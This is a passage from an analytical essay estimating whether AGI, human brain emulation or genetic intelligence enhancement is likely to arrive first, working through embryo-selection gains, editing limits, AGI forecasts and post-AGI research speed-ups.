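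Schons is also forecasting something less than a mind upload. He expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. He calls the flawless transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". Binder suspects that this emulation would also have frozen synapses. Hanson's contract lawyer could start work immediately because she already knew the law. A generic emulation would have to learn it first, which it couldn't do if its synapses were frozen.

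## How much genetic enhancement can change, and how quickly

Genetic enhancement is further along than brain emulation, because parents can already pay to choose an embryo by its predicted intelligence. But the gain is small, and the methods that might produce large gains don't yet work in humans. Any method that starts with an embryo is also slow, because the child has to grow up first.

### What parents gain by choosing an embryo

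A couple's embryos inherit different mixtures of the parents' genes, so they differ in their genetic potential for intelligence. If the parents implant the one with the highest polygenic score, their average gain over picking at random is

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × accuracy × spread

The expected maximum is how far the best of n embryos typically lies above the average, in standard deviations, if the embryos follow a bell curve. For ten embryos it is 1.54. Accuracy is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic potential, which would be 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The spread is the standard deviation of that potential among the embryos. With an accuracy of 0.4 and a spread of 7.5 IQ points, the best of ten embryos would gain

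1.54 × 0.4 × 7.5 ≈ 4.6 IQ points

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, also used a spread of 7.5 points. That is the right number if genes account for half of the variation in IQ, because half of all genetic variation occurs among children of the same parents:

15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5

If genes accounted for 80% of the variation, as some studies of adult twins suggest, the spread would be about 9.5.

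An accuracy of 0.4 now looks too low. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British research database. When one sibling's score was a standard deviation higher than the other's, that sibling's ability was about 0.45 standard deviations higher, after a correction for the unreliability of the test. A smaller American sample gave a similar result. Siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times as much as the scores of unrelated people, so one standard deviation among siblings is worth

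0.45 × 15 × 0.71 ≈ 4.8 IQ points

This number replaces accuracy × spread in the formula. If the spread is 7.5, this number implies an accuracy of 0.64, and the best of ten embryos gains about 7.4 points instead of 4.6.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain at accuracy 0.4 | Gain at accuracy 0.64 | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
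| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 24.3 |

Choosing among ten times as many embryos gives much less than ten times the gain. Few couples have even ten embryos, and Shai Carmi, who worked on an earlier estimate, points out in Neuroscience News' *Simulations suggest embryo selection based on traits like height or IQ* that many get far fewer viable ones from IVF. The best embryo may also fail to implant, and then the parents have to use their second choice.

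Nucleus Genomics advertises a larger number. When it launched its Vitruvian model in September 2026, its founder said the intelligence score could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". But according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the company's own white paper puts the benefit at half the gap, or about 7 points. With five embryos, the benefit is about 5 points. Both benefits match the formula.

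These are averages over many families. Full siblings differ by about 12 IQ points, so even with a gain of 7 points, an embryo picked at random would still have roughly a 30% chance of growing into a cleverer child than the selected one.

### What geneticists dispute

A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated that choosing among five embryos would yield a gain of about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing among ten about 3. The claimed gain has more than doubled in the seven years since, and some geneticists doubt that it is real.

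A sceptical blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that even the best possible score of the usual kind could explain only 14% of the variation in IQ within families. That would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. The new score does not actually break this limit on the test that people took. Its uncorrected correlation is 0.355, which explains about 13% of the variation and gives a gain of just under 6 points. The correction for unreliability adds the rest. The Biobank test has 13 questions and takes only a few minutes, and when people take it twice, their two results correlate at only about 0.61. Random error of this kind hides part of any real relationship, so the researchers divide by the square root of the reliability:

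0.355 ÷ √0.61 ≈ 0.45

The correction seems reasonable, since an embryo's genes affect the person's ability and not their luck on the day of the test. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. According to the post, when a person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average.

It is harder to know whether the new score is as accurate as its makers report, because they sell it and would not publish the full method. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejection for this reason. The editor accepted the paper but acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the reported accuracy.

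Geneticists also disagree about how much of a score's success comes from family circumstances rather than genes. Suppose rich families share certain genetic variants that don't affect learning, and also send their children to better schools. A score that counted those variants would predict exam results quite well across a country but would be useless for choosing between siblings, who go to the same schools. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how early scores had this flaw and why companies have to test theirs on siblings. The new score lost only about 12% of its predictive strength when the researchers compared siblings. A 2025 study of twins, *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, found a larger loss, perhaps partly because it used a different score. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that differences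 between families had a significant influence on educational and cognitive outcomes.

Most of the training data comes from people of European ancestry. In the American sample, the new score kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. If the same were true within families, both groups would gain 4 or 5 points from ten embryos.

Even a much better polygenic score would add only a few IQ points to the gain from embryo selection. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting among ten embryos could gain at most about 9 points using common variants, so the 7 points already achievable are most of that maximum. A score that also captured every rare variant would raise the gain to 11.5 points.

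### What companies may sell

Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names four companies that sell embryo selection: Orchid, Herasight, Nucleus and Genomic Prediction, which Hsu co-founded. Not all advertise intelligence scores, but Herasight does. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight also screens for height and longevity.

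Doctors' organisations mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, contrasts it with tests for an extra chromosome or a single harmful mutation, which are reliable because one identifiable fault causes the disease. The evidence is thin even for common diseases. A 2026 study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, found that the differences between embryos were usually modest and could not determine whether choosing by score would improve a child's health.

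American law largely leaves the decision to clinics and parents. A week before the Vitruvian launch, the advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the cleverest embryo. Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog can't take the test off the market. British and German law allow clinics to test embryos only for serious inherited conditions, which rules out choosing by IQ.

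Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy is restricted almost everywhere. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited human embryo, and British and German law also forbid it. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its annual budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Companies such as Origin Genomics can still do laboratory research, and some of what they learn about preventing disease would also help anyone who wanted to edit for intelligence.

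### Stronger methods and what each one lacks

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They expected much larger effects if it were combined with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

Doctors can collect only a limited number of eggs from a woman in each IVF cycle. If a laboratory could turn some of her skin cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into eggs, she could have hundreds. Used once, this would be only moderately useful, because the best of a hundred embryos gains 12 points instead of 7. The larger gains would come from repeating the process, which is called iterated embryo selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea in its current form to Shulman in 2009. The laboratory would

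- make a batch of embryos and choose the best by polygenic score;
- grow stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn those into new eggs and sperm;
- combine these to make the next batch of embryos, and repeat.

None of the intermediate embryos would become a person, so a generation might take a year or less instead of 25 years. Five rounds at 7.4 points each would add about 37 points, or somewhat less as the useful variation ran out.

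The missing step is making working human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown in a dish, but nobody has reported a human birth from such an egg. Besides the right DNA sequence, eggs and sperm need the right chemical marks, which determine which genes are active. The body resets these marks when it makes an egg or a sperm. A laboratory has to reproduce this reset accurately, and in every round of iterated selection, so small errors could build up before a child was born.

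Iterated selection also raises a question about whose child it would be. Embryos from one couple are brothers and sisters, and crossing them causes inbreeding. To avoid that completely over five rounds, the laboratory would have to start with 32 unrelated people, because each round combines two separate lines:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Each of them would contribute about 3% of the child's DNA. Many parents who would choose among their own embryos might not want a child who got 94% of their DNA from other people. A laboratory could compromise by using fewer people and allowing some inbreeding, but it would then have less variation to select from.

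With editing, parents could still have a child who is genetically theirs. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, compares selection to flipping coins and hoping for heads, and editing to turning the coins over by hand. It estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents', while an embryo with 500 edits would have an IQ about 50 points above theirs, or roughly a tenth of a point per edit.

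According to the essay, researchers could currently make perhaps five edits in an embryo. Too many editing molecules at once kill the cell, and the work has to finish within about a day because edits made after the first division reach only some of the embryo's cells. Five edits of average effect would add half a point, and the five best might add a point or two.

The essay proposes editing stem cells instead. A technician could make a few changes, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, throw away the ones with mistakes and repeat until all 500 edits were in place. But stem cells grown in a dish normally lose the ability to form a whole organism. In December 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported a way to make stem cells that can give rise to a complete animal. The method appeared to work in cells from several mammals, including humans, but nobody has shown that it can produce a healthy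 human embryo.

Even with perfect editing tools, researchers would need to know which DNA letters to change. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant can predict intelligence just because it sits next to one that affects it. This doesn't matter for embryo selection, because the embryo inherits both variants, but editing the wrong one would achieve nothing. Researchers can use statistics to guess which variant is the cause, and the estimate of 50 points allows for some wrong guesses, but nobody has tested those guesses by editing a person.

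The estimate also assumes that many small effects keep adding up. Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations relied on the same assumption, but a 50-point gain is only a little over three and would take an average person to an IQ that a few living people already have. According to the essay, breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by collecting existing variants in one bird, though modern meat chickens are not especially healthy. The essay also notes that breeders had many generations to discard their failures, but parents would not accept such failures.

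### Enhancing adults instead

Pearce hopes that adults will edit their own brains, because somatic enhancement would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The 2026 essay *FAQ* argues that enhancing adults may take just as long. The essay defends reprogenetics (reproductive technology that influences a future child's genome) against the objection that AGI is coming too soon.

Delivery is the most obvious obstacle. To treat sickle-cell disease, doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them in a laboratory and put them back, but they can't do that with a brain. The editing molecules would have to get past the skull and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out of brain tissue, and then reach a useful share of the brain's 86 billion neurons without provoking a dangerous immune reaction.

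Some evidence also suggests that many of the relevant genes act mainly while the brain is growing. EA3, a study of educational attainment in 1.1 million people, found that the genes with the strongest links to education are most active in the brain before the late stages of pregnancy. The weaker links did not show this pattern, so some variants probably still matter in adults. But an adult brain has lost many of its early connections and much of its ability to grow new ones, and it is less able than a growing brain to adjust to an unusual gene.

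*FAQ* gives the most weight to the slowness of trials. To learn which variants raise intelligence in children, researchers can compare the billions of people who already carry different ones. No such data exist for a new treatment in adults. A volunteer might need a year or more to develop new ways of thinking, and would then provide a single data point. Repeated IQ tests are unreliable because people improve with practice. Animals are useful for testing safety but not for testing whether a treatment makes humans cleverer. If it took three years to develop each version, treat volunteers and measure the results, eight versions would take

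8 × 3 = 24 years

By then a child from an embryo chosen at the start would be an adult.

The argument is persuasive for large gains, though its author works on reprogenetics and agrees that a Manhattan Project-scale effort might make adult enhancement faster. The argument is weaker for small gains, because a pill that slightly improved scientists' concentration would need no surgery, and millions of people could take it within a few years of approval.

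The essay also makes embryo methods sound quicker than they probably are. It says they need little testing from start to finish, because people born with favourable genes already show what those genes do. That is true of selection, but eggs grown in a dish and embryos with 500 edits do not occur in nature. Cautious regulators would want to see the first such children grow up before allowing many more, and even a ten-year wait would delay the main wave of enhanced people by that long.

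### How long a population takes to change

Suppose that parents enhance 1% of all babies from 2030 onwards. This is generous, because IVF of every kind accounts for roughly that share of the world's births or somewhat less. In 2060, people aged 20 to 65 will be those born between 1995 and 2040. That is 45 years of births, and only the last ten include anyone enhanced:

10 ÷ 45 × 1% ≈ 0.22%

If 1% of babies born from 2030 onward were enhanced, about one working-age person in 450 would be enhanced in 2060, and the oldest would be 30. The share would reach 0.56% in 2075 and 1% only in 2095, when the last people born before 2030 turned 65.

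If each enhanced person gained 7 IQ points, the average IQ of the working-age population in 2060 would rise by about 0.015 points. A gain of 50 points each would raise it by only 0.11. Cheaper measures can raise the average far more. A commenter on *New cause area*, a forum post that recommends funding human intelligence amplification, says a charity working to remove lead from paint and other products can raise IQ for less than a dollar per point.

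### Whether a few exceptional people would be enough

*New cause area* replies that averages are the wrong measure. It argues that humanity is short of good ideas and that a small number of extremely able people produce a large share of them. Lead removal is worthwhile, but the same lead can be removed only once, and removing it mostly restores the ability people would otherwise have had.

Whether this reply works depends heavily on the size of the gain. Take a million births, with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 32 of those children would naturally have an IQ above 160. If parents enhance 10,000 of the million, the number changes as follows:

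| Enhancement of 1% of births | People above 160 per million births |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Best of ten embryos (7 points) | 33 |
| 500 successful edits (50 points) | About 2,550 |

Embryo selection makes each selected child about six times as likely to have an IQ above 160, but so few children are selected that the total number of people above 160 hardly changes. Editing on the scale that *How to Make Superbabies* describes would multiply that number by about 80 but barely change the population's average IQ. The reply is therefore a good one only for methods that don't exist yet, not for the embryo selection now on sale.

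The essay itself says that many people with exceptional IQs never make an important discovery. *FAQ* adds that wisdom, creativity and persistence are probably harder to increase than intelligence, so enough people would have to be enhanced for some of them to have these qualities by chance. This makes it less likely that a handful of enhanced people would be enough, though 2,500 per million births would be far more than that.

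A commenter on *New cause area* objects that the world may already have enough ideas and too few people who can carry them out. This is often true of problems like malaria, where bed nets and drugs exist but are hard to get to people. But in mathematics, or in a science that has stopped making progress, one person of unusual ability could matter more than thousands of competent ones. Some people would also use their ability badly, and another commenter warns that highly intelligent humans would still have tribal loyalties and strong emotions.

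Exceptional people take as long to grow up as anyone else. For a laboratory to be able to make hundreds of edits safely by 2040, several of the missing steps would have to go well. Even then, the first edited children would not turn 25 until 2065. A few might do important work at 18, as some mathematicians have, but that would save only seven years. *FAQ* concedes that if AGI arrives within 15 years, reprogenetics will be "almost totally useless" for preparing for it.

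## When AI is expected, and the chance of each order of arrival

Recent forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to about 2050, whereas the late 2040s would be an optimistic date for the first human brain emulation. AI is therefore more likely to arrive before emulation than after it. How much more likely depends on which AI forecast is right, and forecasters don't all define AGI the same way.

### What forecasters expect, and what they mean by it

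The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates. By its definition, a superhuman AI researcher has arrived when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than leading human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so these are closer to estimates of how soon AI could arrive than of when it will.

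The group has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had just moved his median date for an easier milestone, the automation of a company's software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, Lifland had moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that AI is arriving sooner than most people thought, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

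The forecasting website Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who takes part. In late October 2026, its median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of the second forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a handful of tests, such as a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger standard also requires passing a long Turing test and having a robot that can assemble a model car, so an AI could do all white-collar work and still fall short. The forecasts are not fully consistent, because another one puts superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be January 2030, ten months before the first general system.

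A panel of AI experts expects a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

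Small differences in wording can matter more than differences between forecasters. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of being able to automate every occupation at 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, proposes the demanding test of training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, Tom's Guide reports.

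### The evidence for early dates

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

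The panel's mistake was common. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than 2050, though a panel can be wrong about next year's programming tests and still be right about how long AI will take to master every office job.

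Task length is also hard to convert into an arrival date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks need few new ideas and their answers are easy to check. It predicts that the tasks AI can complete 90% of the time will be more like hours or days long. The AI Futures Project admits that nobody knows what task length would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite length would.

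In August 2026 the group therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20, a gain of 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

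That leads to the spring of 2028. But Kokotajlo also gave 1.04 as a rough lower bound for the present speed-up, from a METR experiment that METR itself thought had underestimated the effect. Starting there gives

log₂(19 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months

and a date in the spring of 2030. Uncertainty about how useful AI is today is enough to move the forecast by two years.

Asking programmers doesn't remove this uncertainty. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the speed-up had grown from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

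METR later got a closer look. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of it. On that guess, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to

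1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a chance of under 4% for an effect that large by November. METR's finding was the biggest reason for their new dates.

The finding is less certain than the headline number suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Much of the acceleration is in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, acknowledges that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Outsiders can't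 check the acceleration in the unreleased models, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model also told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. The staff may have exaggerated, but that would explain only part of the gap. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that more code doesn't bring an equal gain in research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. For example, if programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, she can at most double her output, because the rest of her work takes as long as before.

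### The case against confident short timelines

*FAQ*, a 2026 essay in defence of reprogenetics, objects to giving AGI more than about an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years. It counts a system as AGI only if the system can think its way through new problems and improve itself, well enough that it would probably take over the world soon after someone built it.

The essay accepts that AI has improved rapidly but attributes this to training on enormous amounts of human work. Models are skilful roughly where there is plenty of that work to copy. They still need far more examples than people do, and are much worse at coming up with good new concepts. If most of their ability is borrowed, their rapid improvement may show how quickly developers are using up human knowledge, rather than how close they are to building a mind that could have produced it. It concludes that nobody can be very confident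 that researchers already have most of the ideas AGI needs.

The same author doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important research, because a shortage of code isn't what holds it back. METR's result counts against this, since it measured how fast models improved, not how much code people wrote. But it covered only well-specified tasks, where AI should do best if the author is right. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

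PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have given both answers. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

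The essay makes a good case for a wide range of dates, but not for a late one. One of its own illustrations gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it arrives within 15 years is then

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

A yearly chance of 10%, which the author calls extremely aggressive, gives 79%.

### From dates to odds

Constant yearly chances also give a simple way to compare AI with emulation. Let *a* be the rate at which AI tends to arrive and *u* the rate for emulation (*u* for uploading), and suppose that neither affects the other. Then

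P(AI first) = a ÷ (a + u)

Each rate is about 0.69 divided by the median waiting time. If AI has a median of 10 years and emulation one of 40, the rates are 0.069 and 0.017, and

0.069 ÷ (0.069 + 0.017) ≈ 80%

Emulation would come first the other 20% of the time. The forty-year figure is close to the 2064 median from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). The ten-year figure is only an example, and all the odds calculated here are illustrations, not forecasts.

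A constant yearly chance is unrealistic for emulation, because it allows someone to emulate a human brain next year, before anyone has mapped a mouse's. Suppose instead that emulation is impossible for 20 years, which roughly fits Schons's optimistic date, but that its median stays at 40. Emulation can win only if AI takes longer than 20 years. With a 10-year median, that happens a quarter of the time. From then on, emulation has a median of 20 more years and AI one of 10, so emulation wins a third of the remaining cases:

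¼ × ⅓ ≈ 8%

The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is 24 years away, which raises emulation's chance to about 31%. But that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057, or 31 years from now. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all.) A constant yearly chance with a 31-year median fits the panel's answers quite well. It gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, 42% by 2050, 58% by 2065 and 81% by 2100, while the panel's answers imply 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

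| Median wait for AI | Emulation first, constant yearly chance | Emulation first, impossible for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Metaculus, November 2030) | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 20% | 8% |
| 24 years (expert panel, if AGI arrives before 2100) | 38% | 31% |
| 31 years (expert panel, overall) | 44% | 39% |

AI is the most likely to come first in every row. If AI is close, the odds depend heavily on whether emulation has any chance of arriving in the next 20 years. If AI is decades away, those 20 years matter much less, and the odds are close to even.

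### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the two dates as independent, but some causes would affect both. A long shortage of computer chips or research money would delay AI and emulation together. This would usually lower emulation's chance of coming first, because emulation can come first only if AI is late. In the 10-year example, if the cause of AI's delay also made emulation impossible for 30 years instead of 20, emulation's chance would fall from 8% to 4%. A law against advanced AI would raise emulation's chance, since it would delay only AI.

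AI could also speed up emulation before anyone builds AGI, as PATHFINDER has begun to do for brain mapping. If such tools cut the minimum wait for emulation from 20 years to 10 and the median wait from 40 to 30, its chance in the same example would double to about 17%. But AGI would probably be near by the time AI could take ten years off brain research, so emulation might gain less than this.

Influence in the other direction would favour AI. If Bostrom is right that brain research will help to produce AI first, AI becomes more likely to arrive just as emulation gets close, so the formula overstates emulation's chance of coming first in later years. The formula also assumes that both technologies eventually arrive, but emulation may never do so.

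### Forecasts of the order itself

In October 2026, 92 forecasters on Metaculus together gave mind uploading a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on an older Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), together gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first way anyone achieves human-level digital intelligence.

These answers are close to the 0.5% in the table, though partly by luck. The 2025 forecasts for emulation alone had a median of November 2073 and a 25% chance of arriving by January 2042. With AGI expected around 2030, emulation would have roughly a 10% chance of coming first, not 1%, if the two dates were independent. The numbers make more sense if forecasters think an early emulation would probably come after AGI and with its help. Even so, they gave uploading only a 4.5% chance of arriving within five years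 of AGI. The difference between 0.5% and 2% means little, since forecasters have little to gain from getting such small numbers exactly right.

A play-money betting market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, gave a probability of 38%. One participant who had published research on emulation wrote that he had become much more pessimistic about its coming before AGI. Very few people have traded in the market, and the 38% applies only if nobody has built human-level AI by then. With a 10-year median for AI, that condition has about a 15% chance of being true, so the chance of an upload before both AGI and 2053 would be

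0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 6%

If the expert panel's dates are right, the condition has about a 56% chance, and the result is 21%. So someone could accept the market's price and still think emulation is very unlikely to come first.

### Why genetic enhancement needs a threshold

None of these questions covers genetic enhancement, and its chance of coming first can't be calculated until someone states how large an effect counts as arrival. If selling embryo screening is enough, genetic enhancement has already come first.

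A more demanding threshold gives a later date. Suppose again that laboratories can safely make hundreds of edits in an embryo by 2040, so the first edited children turn 25 in 2065. For a fixed date *T* years away and an AI median of *m* years, the chance that AI arrives earlier is

1 − 2^(−T/m)

| What counts as arrival | Assumed date | AI first, 10-year median | AI first, 24-year median | AI first, 31-year median |
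|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents can buy intelligence scores for embryos | Already happened | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Birth of the first heavily edited children | 2040 | 62% | 33% | 27% |
| Those children turn 25 | 2065 | 93% | 68% | 58% |

On the panel's dates, the enhanced children would probably be born before AGI arrives, but AGI would probably arrive before they were old enough to do much about it. For anyone who hopes that enhanced people will influence how AI develops, the date they become old enough to do so is more relevant than the date they are born.

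The threshold also affects the chance that genetic enhancement arrives before emulation. According to *FAQ*, emulation will probably take longer than reprogenetics. In the illustration where emulation is impossible for 20 years, it can't arrive before 2046, so edited babies born in 2040 would certainly come first. By 2065, when those babies turn 25, there would be a 48% chance that emulation had arrived.

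## What would happen to uploading and genetic enhancement after advanced AI

If AGI arrives first, it could speed up both uploading and genetic enhancement, because AI systems could do most of the remaining research. But it could also leave them with little influence. An emulated person might cost far more to run than an AI doing the same job, and a child genetically edited in the year AGI arrives would start work after AI had been changing the world for about 25 years.

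### How soon after AGI someone could upload

Damon Binder estimates the delay in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. He supposes that AI arrives tomorrow and can remove every delay that comes from a shortage of thinking. AI would choose the experiments, and software would correct the brain maps without human help. The laboratory work would remain, and most of it has to happen in order:

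| Step | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cell experiments to find the rules neurons follow | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months | Every failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, however much equipment there is |

If no steps overlapped, this would take 7 to 20 months. Binder calls about six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is more realistic.

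The cell experiments have the widest range because nobody knows how many of them a computer could replace. Binder expects laboratories to need at least one batch of neurons to work out the rules and another to check them. Two batches might be enough if AI could simulate the chemistry of a synapse accurately, but otherwise laboratories might need four. A simulated measurement would now cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. AI could make the simulations much cheaper by finding better algorithms, but a real neuron would still take at least a month to mature.

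More money would mainly speed up the human scan. If 16,000 suitable microscopes could scan a brain in a year, finishing in three months would take 64,000, which would have to be built first. Binder's fastest schedule assumes about $10 billion of equipment.

The schedule also assumes that AI is already superintelligent, which may happen some time after AGI. Even with superintelligence, long-term memory would be slow to test. An emulated mouse could behave normally for a week and still lose all its memories within two months, so researchers would have to run it for two months to find out. They could not compare a human emulation's later life with the original person's, because scanning destroys the brain. A cautious team might want to emulate a monkey first. For these reasons, Binder thinks uploading could come several years after AGI, but probably not as soon as several months after.

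A superintelligent AI might also find a faster way to read a brain than cutting it up and photographing it. Binder doubts this, because a scan has to collect so much detail from such a large volume, but he says he hasn't tried very hard to think of alternatives.

Binder guesses that if AGI were ten years away, the field's progress in those ten years would shorten the wait after AGI by only about two months. AI could redo most of that research much faster.

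### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei considers how much AI could speed up biology as a whole. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tries to work out what would still slow it down.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He is very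 sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't begin until others have finished.

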